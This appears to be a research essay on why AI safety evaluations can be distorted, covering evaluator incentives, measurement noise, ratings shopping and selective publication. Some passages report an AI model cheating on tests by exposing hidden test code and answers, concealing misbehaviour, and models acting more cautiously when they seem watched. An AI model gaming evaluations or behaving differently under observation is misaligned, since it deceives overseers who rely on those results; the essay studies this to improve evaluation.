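Unlike Besley and Prat's incumbent, who can't decide how many outlets learn of a scandal, a developer can decide how many evaluators test an unreleased AI model. In the example, the developer couldn't afford to silence eleven evaluators, but it could invite only four. It could also leave out the evaluator most likely to publish, which is cheaper than paying for silence because an evaluator without access has nothing to suppress. So n should count the evaluators who have the finding, not everyone in the field. Employees, government testers and researchers who study released products can add to that number without the developer's invitation, but they won't all be able to see the same problems.

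The other large difference is that outlets in Besley and Prat's model can publish only news they can prove. Besley and Prat chose this to keep the analysis manageable, and admit that journalists often rely on unofficial sources or personal impressions, as in the Watergate scandal. Developers, by contrast, can dispute most evaluation results by arguing that the tasks were unrealistic, that the evaluator misread the scores, or that the released version will have stronger safeguards. Some of these objections will be right, and readers often can't tell which.

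This matters because a single honest evaluator may no longer be enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that readers think an AI model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that honest evaluators flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Four evaluators all find that the model is dangerous, but the developer persuades three of them to give it a clean report. Readers who believe that all four are honest and err independently will now put the danger at about 2%, below the original 20%. Readers who know that the three clean reports are worthless will put it at 67%. If the fourth evaluator could prove its finding beyond dispute, the developer would gain nothing by persuading the other three.

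When results are open to dispute, an evaluator can also publish an alarming number but raise so many doubts about it that few readers take it seriously. This is less risky than hiding the number, because the evaluator can later point out that it disclosed everything.

### Slanting towards what readers expect

Mariano's model showed how concern for reputation can lead a rating agency to ignore its own evidence. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 paper *Media Bias and Reputation* found a similar bias in the news, even if nobody pays outlets to stay silent. In Besley and Prat's summary, profit-maximising outlets may slant their reports towards what readers already believe in order to seem more credible.

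For example, suppose readers are 90% sure that an AI model is safe. They think an evaluator is equally likely to be skilled, with a 95% chance of judging any model correctly, or unskilled, with a 60% chance. If the evaluator raises an alarm, readers lower their estimate of the chance that it is skilled from 50% to 25%, because unskilled evaluators raise far more false alarms. If it gives a clean report, they raise their estimate to about 60%.

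If the evaluator is skilled and its tests show danger, then given the 90% starting estimate, there is about a 68% chance that the model is dangerous. The evaluator should raise the alarm, but doing so would damage its reputation.

Later feedback can reverse this incentive, though AI evaluators often lack it. If everyone eventually learns that the model was dangerous, readers will put the chance that the evaluator is skilled at about 61% if it raised the alarm and 11% if it didn't. The evaluator doesn't know in advance whether it is right, so it has to weigh both possibilities. In this example, honesty is better for its reputation if the truth has more than about a 66% chance of coming out.

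Competition helps in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model because rival outlets can provide this feedback. If each rival has an independent 25% chance of revealing the truth, the chance that at least one does is 58% with three rivals and 68% with four. In the example, adding the fourth rival is enough to make honesty the better policy.

This bias can also work against the developer, so an evaluator that depends on both worried donors and confident customers will face pressure in both directions. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong each pressure is.

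More competition doesn't remove every kind of bias. David Baron's 2006 paper *Persistent Media Bias* starts with reporters who slant stories for their own reasons. A news organisation could stop them by giving them less freedom, but it may make more money by tolerating the slant, partly because such reporters will accept lower pay. Readers respond by trusting the news less, yet the bias can survive competition. Besley and Prat note that more independent outlets can even increase bias in Baron's work, and also in a model by Mullainathan and Shleifer where readers like having their beliefs confirmed.

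Evaluators that pay lower salaries than developers may also attract people with strong views about AI. Those views might make staff more careful, but might also affect how they judge a borderline result. Adding ten evaluators whose staff share the same views would do little to correct the resulting bias, and adding one whose staff expected a different answer would help more.

Developers can also exploit an evaluator's wish to seem impartial. Jesse Shapiro's 2016 paper *Special Interests and the Media* models a journalist who may know the truth about a policy question, while special interests make false claims that sound credible to voters. She reports the claims because she doesn't want to appear to take sides, so voters can remain uninformed even if she knows the truth. Shapiro applied the model to public ignorance about climate change.

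An evaluator could make the same mistake when a developer disputes its findings. Printing the developer's reply is fair and lets readers see a possible error. But if the evaluator has checked the objection and found it wrong, readers need to know that. Even if the developer pays no one, a report that merely says experts disagree can leave readers no better informed than silence would.

### Games of media and AI developers

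Two largely overlapping groups of researchers published models in 2025 in which the media influence AI developers. They used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread as people copy those who do well. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who can build safe or unsafe products and users who choose whether to adopt them. Users may follow a careful outlet, which costs them something and is usually right about whether a developer is safe, or a free outlet that guesses at random.

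In this game, developers gain much more from being safe when media outlets are accurate. In the main example, a developer earns 0.4 units when a user adopts its product. If every user follows an outlet that is right 90% of the time, users adopt a safe product 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. Safety therefore earns the developer an extra 0.32 units and is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the outlet is right only 60% of the time, the extra income is 0.08 units. In the simulations, safe development broke down when it cost more than about 0.25 units, even with 90% accuracy. This limit is lower than 0.32, probably because some users don't follow the careful outlet.

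The simulations also produced cycles. When many users follow the careful outlet, developers build safe products. Users then see little reason to pay for information and start adopting every product, which makes it profitable to build unsafe ones again. Users return to the careful outlet once enough of them have been harmed. Demand for independent AI evaluation could fall similarly after a few years without serious incidents.

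Whether any developers still built safely at the end depended partly on where the population started. From about 39% of more than a million starting positions, the population ended with no developer building safely and no user adopting. Smaller populations could escape this state in simulations where individuals occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

In that game, the careful outlet always investigates. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added regulators and made the commentators self-interested, so that they choose whether to pay for an investigation. Commentators who investigate always give the right recommendation. Those who don't are wrong with probability w, and a wrong recommendation costs them reputation. When users follow recommendations, the payoffs imply that investigating is worthwhile if

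cost of investigating < w × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong)

Investigators gain nothing from their effort if nobody follows their recommendations. An easy question also discourages investigation, because a commentator can guess the answer. If 95% of AI models were safe, an evaluator that called every model safe without investigating properly would be wrong only 5% of the time, but it would miss every dangerous model. If it gained 10 units of reputation for being right and lost 10 for being wrong, it would investigate only if it would rather do the work than lose 1 unit of reputation.

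Neither game models capture. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave biased media to future work, and Balabanova and colleagues' game includes no payments from developers to commentators. The games are more useful for showing that honest evaluation can fail because it is expensive, inaccurate or ignored, even when no developer tries to influence it.

### When more evaluators help

Competition protects readers in Besley and Prat's model because a government that wants to hide a scandal needs every outlet to stay silent. In the credit-rating models, competition often harms readers because companies choose who rates them and need only one agency to give them a good rating.

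Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of giving a dangerous AI model a clean report by honest mistake, and that their mistakes are independent. With one evaluator, the danger goes undetected 20% of the time. If four evaluators test the model and all publish, the chance that they all miss the danger is 0.16%. But if the developer can shop around the four for a clean report, as issuers do with credit ratings, it will get one 59% of the time. Whether extra evaluators make the public safer therefore depends on whether the developer can choose which report to publish.

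Real evaluators' mistakes aren't independent, because evaluators use similar tests, hire people with similar training and often get access for the same few days. If all four relied on the same flawed method, the chance that they would all miss the danger would be closer to 20% than to 0.16%. Shared mistakes would also make shopping around less useful to the developer, because evaluators using the same method would usually reach the same answer.

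The number of evaluators is therefore a poor measure of how well competition works. Four evaluators protect the public best if they all have enough access to find the problem, use different methods and can publish without the developer's consent. Readers also need to know that all four took part, because otherwise they can't tell whether a single clean report came from the only evaluator or from one of four. A developer that can keep the other three reports private doesn't need to pay any evaluator to stay silent.

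## How noise and stakes change the incentive to distort

The noisier an evaluator's tests, the more easily it can pass off a distorted report as an honest mistake. But sensible readers also give a noisy report less weight, so distorting it does less to change their minds. More noise can therefore either strengthen or weaken the incentive to distort.

### How much noise makes shading pay

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. An evaluator gives an AI model a hazard score, with higher scores meaning more danger. The evaluator's honest scores are right on average but vary around the truth with a standard deviation of σ. The evaluator is considering lowering the score by 1 point to please the developer.

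Someone later learns the true score, and accuses the evaluator of shading if its report was more than 1.645σ too low. Honest reports fall that far below the truth only 5% of the time. If the evaluator takes off a point, the chance of an accusation is

p = Φ(1/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Before they see the report, readers have a rough estimate of the score, with a variance of 1. They think the report is honest and know that its noise has variance σ², so they move their estimate 1/(1 + σ²) of the way towards the reported score. This fraction is the weight they give the report, so each point of shading moves their estimate by that fraction of a point. The evaluator earns $6 million for each point it moves readers' estimate and loses $10 million if someone accuses it of shading.

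| σ | Chance of accusation | Readers' weight | Gain at $6 million per point | Expected loss | Gain at $10 million per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.8 | $4.8 million | $6.4 million | $8 million |
| 1 | 26% | 0.5 | $3 million | $2.6 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 13% | 0.2 | $1.2 million | $1.3 million | $2 million |

At $6 million per point, the gain from shading a report exceeds the expected loss only when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, readers would largely believe a shaded report, but the check would probably expose it. When σ is 2, the check would probably miss the shading, but readers would hardly react to the report. At $10 million per point, the gain exceeds the expected loss at all three levels of noise.

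The result for σ = 2 is close, and it changes if the evaluator counts only the risk that shading adds. Even an honest evaluator has a 5% chance of being falsely accused, which costs it $0.5 million on average. Subtracting this leaves an expected loss of about $0.8 million at σ = 2, so shading is profitable there too at $6 million per point. It is still most profitable at σ = 1 and unprofitable at σ = 0.5.

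The example holds fixed the size of the shading, the penalty, the readers' starting uncertainty and the rule for accusations. If the evaluator could choose how much to shade, it would gain from taking off a quarter of a point even at σ = 0.5, because that would earn it $1.2 million and add about $0.8 million to its expected loss. More accurate tests may therefore lead a dishonest evaluator to shade less, but not to stop.

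The example also assumes that somebody eventually learns the true score. With a frontier model, people can usually only test it again. If the second test is as noisy as the first and the checker keeps the false accusation rate at 5%, the chance of an accusation at σ = 0.5 falls from 64% to 41%. Shading by a full point then pays at all three levels of noise, even at $6 million per point.

Checking many reports together detects shading better than checking one, because random errors tend to cancel out and shading doesn't. Suppose an evaluator with σ = 2 takes a point off the score in every report, and someone learns the true scores of 16 of the models. The average of 16 honest errors has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the checker has a 64% chance of detecting the shading, compared with 13% for a single report. But this requires 16 comparable reports from the same evaluator.

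Improving a noisy test can also make shading more tempting. At $6 million per point and with the full expected loss counted, an evaluator that improved its test from σ = 2 to σ = 1 would switch from reporting honestly to shading. Readers' average squared error would still fall from 0.8 to 0.75, because the better test would more than offset the shading. But their estimates would be half a point too low on average, which matters a great deal if readers use those estimates to decide whether a model is safe to release.

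### Evidence from company accounts

Economists have looked for both effects of noise in company accounts, where managers may make honest mistakes or deliberately mislead investors. *Imperfect Accounting and Reporting Bias* (Fang, Huang and Wang, 2017) found unintentional misstatements in 2.75% of firm-quarters and intentional ones in 1.21% among US firms from 1996 to 2005. Fang (2021) summarised the paper in a letter to the American securities regulator.

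In industries where honest errors were more common, investors reacted less to surprises in reported earnings, and deliberate misstatements were harder to detect. As the rate of honest errors rose, firms became more likely to misstate their earnings deliberately, up to a point, and then less likely. That point was high compared with the average error rate, so Fang and her coauthors think that for most firms the lower risk of detection mattered more than the weaker reaction from investors.

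The study counts only misstatements that were discovered, and classifies them as deliberate partly by whether regulators investigated. If noise hides fraud, the study will miss more of it in the noisiest industries, and these missed cases may partly explain why measured fraud falls at high error rates. The study also looked at managers reporting on their own firms. It is good evidence that both effects exist, but provides little evidence of how large they are for AI evaluators.

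### Whether readers know about the noise

Noise reduces the gain from shading only if readers take it into account. Suppose σ is 2 but readers treat the report as if σ were 0.5. They will give it a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2, so at $6 million per point the evaluator will gain $4.8 million by shading, while its expected loss stays at $1.3 million. This is a much stronger incentive to shade than any in the table at that price.

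Some readers of AI evaluations probably make this mistake. METR's time-horizon chart shows each AI model as a dot, and Lee pointed out that readers had to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 to see its wide confidence interval. METR staff urged people not to treat the estimate as certain. One of them, David Rein, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Expert readers can be much stricter. Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk through automated research relied partly on a survey about how staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed the case and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, in a later assessment, also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees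 estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A company would gain little with a reader like METR by exaggerating such figures, though it might gain a lot with the public.

### Readers who expect bias and correct for it

The readers in the example believe that the evaluator is honest. If they knew that it always took a point off, they could add the point back and learn as much as they would from an honest report. The evaluator would still have a reason to shade, because readers would add a point even to an honest report, making the model look more dangerous than it was. Evaluators could therefore all end up shading their reports without fooling anyone.

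Bias does more harm when readers don't know its size. Suppose half of all evaluators take off 2 points, the rest take off none, and readers can't tell which are which. Readers can do no better than add 1 point to every report. This removes the bias on average but leaves each report biased by 1 point, up or down, which adds 1 to the variance of the error. With σ at 1, the weight that readers should give each report, honest or not, falls from a half to a third.

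Fischer and Verrecchia analysed this problem for company earnings in 2000. Nguyen (2015) explains in *Reporting Bias* that investors in their model can't fully correct for a manager's bias because they can't see what the manager hopes to achieve. If they knew the manager's aims exactly, they could subtract the bias and lose no information.

Better knowledge of an evaluator's incentives can also increase shading, so disclosing a conflict of interest may leave the temptation in place or even strengthen it. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019), a study of financial reporting, explains that share prices react more strongly to reports when investors better understand managers' incentives to misreport, so managers gain more by biasing those reports. The same could happen to evaluators. At $6 million per point and a weight of a third, one point of shading earns $2 million, less than the extra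 expected loss of about $2.1 million at σ = 1. If the evaluator's incentives become known and the weight returns to a half, the same shading earns $3 million and becomes worthwhile. Readers who make the right correction still learn more than before, so the added temptation isn't a good reason to keep an evaluator's incentives secret.

*How Much Does The Market Know* also notes that investors rely less on a manager's report when they have good information from other sources, which reduces the bias in the report. Independent evidence about an AI model could similarly reduce bias in safety evaluations, even if it never exposed a dishonest evaluator, because each evaluator's report would have less influence and a developer would gain less by paying for a favorable one.

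Bias is especially hard to correct for if readers don't know its direction. A developer may want a low score for dangerous capabilities, to avoid expensive safeguards, but a high score for general ability, to impress investors. METR's time horizon can serve as evidence of both. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores. An evaluator trying to please a developer might therefore skew a time horizon up or down.

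### What happens when the stakes rise

Higher stakes make it more valuable to change readers' minds. In the example, raising the reward from $6 million to $10 million per point made shading profitable at every level of noise. But if the penalty rose in the same proportion, from $10 million to about $16.7 million, the higher stakes wouldn't change whether shading was profitable. The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on whether scrutiny and penalties keep up with the reward.

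Outsiders may check an evaluator's result when it becomes famous and the data are public. METR's time-horizon chart has attracted so much attention from investors and policymakers that outsiders have repeatedly checked it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used METR's public data to recalculate the horizons with different statistical methods. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. An evaluator that distorted such a prominent measurement would be much more likely to be caught than one that distorted an obscure test.

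The penalty for shading findings is limited, because an evaluator can't lose more than all its future business. If that business is worth $10 million, the penalty can't exceed $10 million, even if the reward for shading rises tenfold. The staff's reluctance to mislead the public may not grow as much as the reward either.

High stakes can also make a result harder to check, if the developer considers the evidence too sensitive to publish. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring activity within its own AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and invited METR to examine the claim.

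METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reported that the figure in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. An honest analyst could put the speed-up on either side of Anthropic's threshold, and a change far smaller than the measurement error could decide whether the company seemed to have crossed it.

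Very few people can check the estimate. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that might help other developers. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nothing suggests that METR distorted the result, and its figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published. But outsiders would be unlikely to catch an evaluator that did distort such a result, even though the stakes were very high.

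### Why rare disasters give little feedback

Even a dangerous model will usually cause no disaster in a given year, so a clean record is weak evidence that an evaluator is careful.

Suppose models cleared by a careful evaluator each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and models cleared by a lenient one have a 3% chance. A reader initially thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be careful or lenient. The evaluator clears ten models, and a year passes without a disaster. This would happen about 90% of the time with a careful evaluator and 74% of the time with a lenient one, so the reader should now be only 55% sure that the evaluator is careful. After ten such years the reader could be 88% sure, but by then the models and tests would have changed so much that the record might be irrelevant.

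Slow feedback also weakens deterrence, because the evaluator may have closed, or its staff moved on, by the time a disaster exposes the shading.

Smaller incidents could provide earlier feedback, but they can be hard to interpret. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that models are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection, so a decline won't necessarily show which evaluators were right to clear them.

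### How noisy current measurements are

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon shows how large the uncertainty can be. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score its work, and in another task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

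METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. When METR left out the attempts with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

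METR's confidence intervals give rough values of σ. A time horizon can't be negative and its errors tend to be proportional, so it makes sense to measure σ in natural logarithms, where one unit means a factor of about 2.7. If the errors are roughly normal on this scale, σ is the logarithm of the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end, divided by 3.92. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model.

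| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Approximate σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.7 |

These values are crude because the intervals are lopsided, but they are within or close to the illustration's range. Shading by one unit would mean reporting 11.3 hours as about 4.2 hours. If someone later learned the truth, the chance of an accusation would be about 60% with the narrower GPT-5.6 Sol interval and 14% with the wider one.

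The choice of scoring rule mattered more than the noise within each rule. Changing the rule reduced the estimate from 71 hours to 11.3, a drop of 1.8 units, which is nearly twice the shading in the example. An evaluator that wanted a lower number could get one by choosing a defensible rule, without altering any data. METR avoided this problem by publishing all three estimates and stating which one followed its standard method.

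When its own measurement failed, METR had to rely more on other evidence, including the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a reasonable way to handle a noisy test, but it gives the developer more influence because the evaluator's conclusion depends more on what the developer tells it.

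### Where the errors come from

Some of the uncertainty in METR's estimates is ordinary sampling error. Adding tasks would reduce it, but by less than if all the tasks were independent. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. In the extreme case where a model always passed or failed a whole family together, the suite would provide only 79 independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error would be about 1.7 times as large as with 228 independent tasks.

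The human completion times also add some uncertainty, because METR typically based each one on about four attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

A shortage of long tasks causes a different problem. When METR (2026) updated its suite in January, it increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If a model solves most of these, repeating the shorter tasks won't show how much further its abilities extend, however many times they are run. Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts made the shortage worse, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

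METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Such tasks are more like real research, but they can't be marked automatically, so the evaluator must rely more on its own judgement.

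Weak elicitation biases capability scores downwards, and repeating the same test doesn't correct this. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An evaluator that wants to please a developer can therefore stop looking for better prompts a little early, without falsifying anything, and nobody will be able to tell that it didn't just run out of time.

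AI models can also distort tests of their own behaviour. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied the user's apparent identity. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. If models behave better with evaluators than with the public, even an honest evaluator's findings will be too reassuring.

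Analysts also have to make choices that affect the result. METR couldn't obtain enough valid measurements of human time for 29% of its tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model.

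The choice of statistical model also affects the results. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold. Their more flexible models predicted the results of held-out tasks better. Analysts can use such tests to choose between methods, instead of choosing the one whose answer they prefer.

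A larger source of systematic error is the difference between test tasks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, because an expert may finish a task in a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. Running the same benchmark more times would not close the rest of the gap.

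An evaluator can limit its room to shade the results by deciding on its methods before seeing them, including how it will count cheating and when it will stop trying to improve the prompts. The plan may not suit a model that behaves unexpectedly. If the evaluator has to depart from the plan, it can publish the results of both methods so that readers can see how much the change mattered. Such a plan won't stop a developer from picking the best of several honest results.

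## Bias from choosing the tests, the evaluators and the results

A developer that commissions five evaluations of an AI model and publishes only one can mislead the public even if all five evaluators are honest. Suppose the model's true hazard score is 1.0, the developer has promised to release only models scoring below 0.5, and each evaluator's score varies around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single evaluation will wrongly pass the model about 16% of the time. With five independent evaluations, the chance that at least one passes the model rises to 58%, and the lowest score averages about 0.42, which is under the limit.

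### What the choice is worth

The size of this bias depends on the noise and on how many results the developer can choose from. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| Number of results | Average distance of the lowest below the truth | Average lowest score in the example | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.72 | 29% |
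| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.42 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.23 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.07 | 97% |

A common approximation for the second column is σ√(2 ln N), where N is the number of results. It is much too high when N is small. For five results it gives 1.79σ, which is about 1.5 times the correct figure, and for two it gives more than twice the correct figure.

The first extra result helps the developer most. Going from one result to two lowers the expected score by 0.56σ, while going from 10 to 20 lowers it by 0.33σ. Choosing among evaluators also helps less if they share some of their errors. If half of the variance comes from a source common to all five evaluators, such as the same set of tasks, the lowest score averages about 0.59 instead of 0.42.

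Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled this kind of choice in credit ratings. Issuers in their model see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable one before auctioning their assets. Agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping around, but once assets are complex enough, their ratings vary enough to make shopping worthwhile.

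A developer likewise has more reason to shop for evaluations when its AI model is hard to measure. If each point off the hazard score is worth $6 million to the developer and an extra evaluation costs $300,000, buying a second evaluation just to choose the lower score is worthwhile whenever σ, the standard deviation of the measurement error, is above about 0.09 points. More precise tests would therefore reduce shopping as well as random error.

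### Choosing the evaluator and the question

A developer can also choose an evaluator likely to produce a favourable result before anyone runs a test, because evaluators' methods differ in predictable ways. It would then be less likely to have an unfavourable result to hide. For instance, two honest evaluators could reach very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol if one counted its cheating as failure and the other left it out. A developer that wanted a low figure could learn each evaluator's rule from earlier reports, or by trying their published methods in-house, and hire the one whose rule gave the lower figure.

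Readers could look out for evaluators chosen for their leniency if reports explained how the evaluator got the job, but few have done so. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored how fully 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 2023 to early 2025 disclosed various details, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The average score for disclosing how the auditors were chosen and paid was 0.15. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero, including all seven from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show that anyone chose an evaluator for its leniency. Some evaluators now disclose more. SecureBio, for example, names the clients that pay it.

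Limiting which areas are tested can have the same effect as choosing a lenient evaluator. For example, a model might complete 10% of hazardous tasks in each of four areas and 60% in a fifth, for an average of 20% across all five. If the developer asks for an assessment of only the first four, the evaluator will correctly report 10%, and further testing in those areas will not reveal the higher rate in the fifth.

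A fixed, public list of tests also lets developers work on the listed tasks and neglect the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, prove that if an evaluator doesn't know about some of the tasks that matter to society, no reward based on a predictable list can guarantee the best model for society. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a list the developer can't see, the developer has a reason to improve on every task it thinks might come up. This works best when the developer's guesses about the list match what matters to the public.

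Randomness has a cost, because a score based on one task is very noisy. Using k tasks reduces the variance to roughly 1/k of its original value, but it also tells the developer more about the list each time. In one version of the model, the upper limit on society's loss after t rounds is proportional to

kt / (kt + M)

where M is the number of possible tasks. With 100 possible tasks and five in each round, this fraction is about 5% after one round and 50% after 20. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can counteract the leak by continually adding tasks of new kinds. More tasks of the old kinds wouldn't be enough.

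A developer that pays for a test may also learn about it early. OpenAI has invested in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's connection with the benchmark as a real example of sponsorship, where the sponsor may learn which skills a test rewards before its competitors do. FrontierMath measures general ability, so a developer would want a high score on it.

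The funding alone doesn't show that OpenAI gained an unfair advantage. One way to check would be to compare its models' scores on problems the company could have seen with their scores on problems it couldn't. If OpenAI's models scored higher on the first set but other developers' models didn't, that would be evidence of an advantage.

### Choosing the version of the model

Near the end of training, a developer often has several versions of a model, each slightly better at different things. Releasing the safest one is good practice, but the version that scores best on a noisy test probably got there partly by luck. If the true differences between versions are about as large as the noise, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version will disappear on a retest. A new test of the chosen version removes this bias, as long as the developer can't discard that result too. The developer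 also has to release the version that the evaluator tested.

The best-documented case of choosing among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI capabilities run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts these votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions, or 43 including those on the site's vision leaderboard. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

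Two identical copies of a small model, entered under different names to see how much luck could contribute, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 isn't surprising. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their average.

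Real versions differ in quality too, so the gain from choosing is larger. Two versions of a bigger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their paper reports inconsistent gains, about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and about 100 points for ten in the summary of findings.

Testing many versions can also help a developer prepare for the test. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one private version to testing three, their share of visitors' prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, filling 70% of a model's training mixture with data from the site raised its win rate on a similar benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

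Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Many of the researchers also work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, which they acknowledge. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend much on trusting them, because noisy scores give an advantage to a developer that can submit several times and keep the best score.

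### Stopping when the score looks good

Evaluators often test in batches, and someone has to decide when to stop. Suppose σ is 0.5 for each batch in the opening example. An evaluator that commits to averaging five batches will wrongly pass the dangerous model only about 1% of the time. If it checks the running average after each batch and stops as soon as the average is below 0.5, it will pass the model about 20% of the time. Every score is genuine, and the evaluator may think it is just saving the client money.

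The developer can create the same bias by allowing extra time only after a bad result. A second test may be justified, because the developer may have fixed a fault or found a mistake in the first test. But retesting only after failures gives another chance to dangerous models that correctly failed as well as to safe models that failed by chance, and dangerous models that passed by luck are never retested. With one retest after each failure, the chance of passing the model in the example rises from 16% to 29%.

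An evaluator that wants the option of stopping early can limit the bias by requiring much stronger evidence to pass a model after one batch than after five.

### What readers can learn from a selected result

If the contract lets the developer decide what to publish, the developer can also wait for all the results and withhold the ones it dislikes. The harm depends on how much readers know about the selection. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a reader who knows how many results there were can learn more from the most favourable one than from one chosen at random.

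For example, suppose a reader wants to distinguish a dangerous model with a true score of 1.0 from a safe one with a true score of 0, and is willing to clear 10% of dangerous models by mistake. With a single result and normal errors, the reader clears any model that scores below 0.36 and wrongly flags 24% of safe models. If the reader knows that the result is the lowest of five, the cutoff falls to about −0.02 and only 4% of safe models are wrongly flagged. Picking the lowest result lowers the scores of both kinds of model, which the reader can correct for, but it also reduces their spread, which makes the two kinds easier to tell apart.

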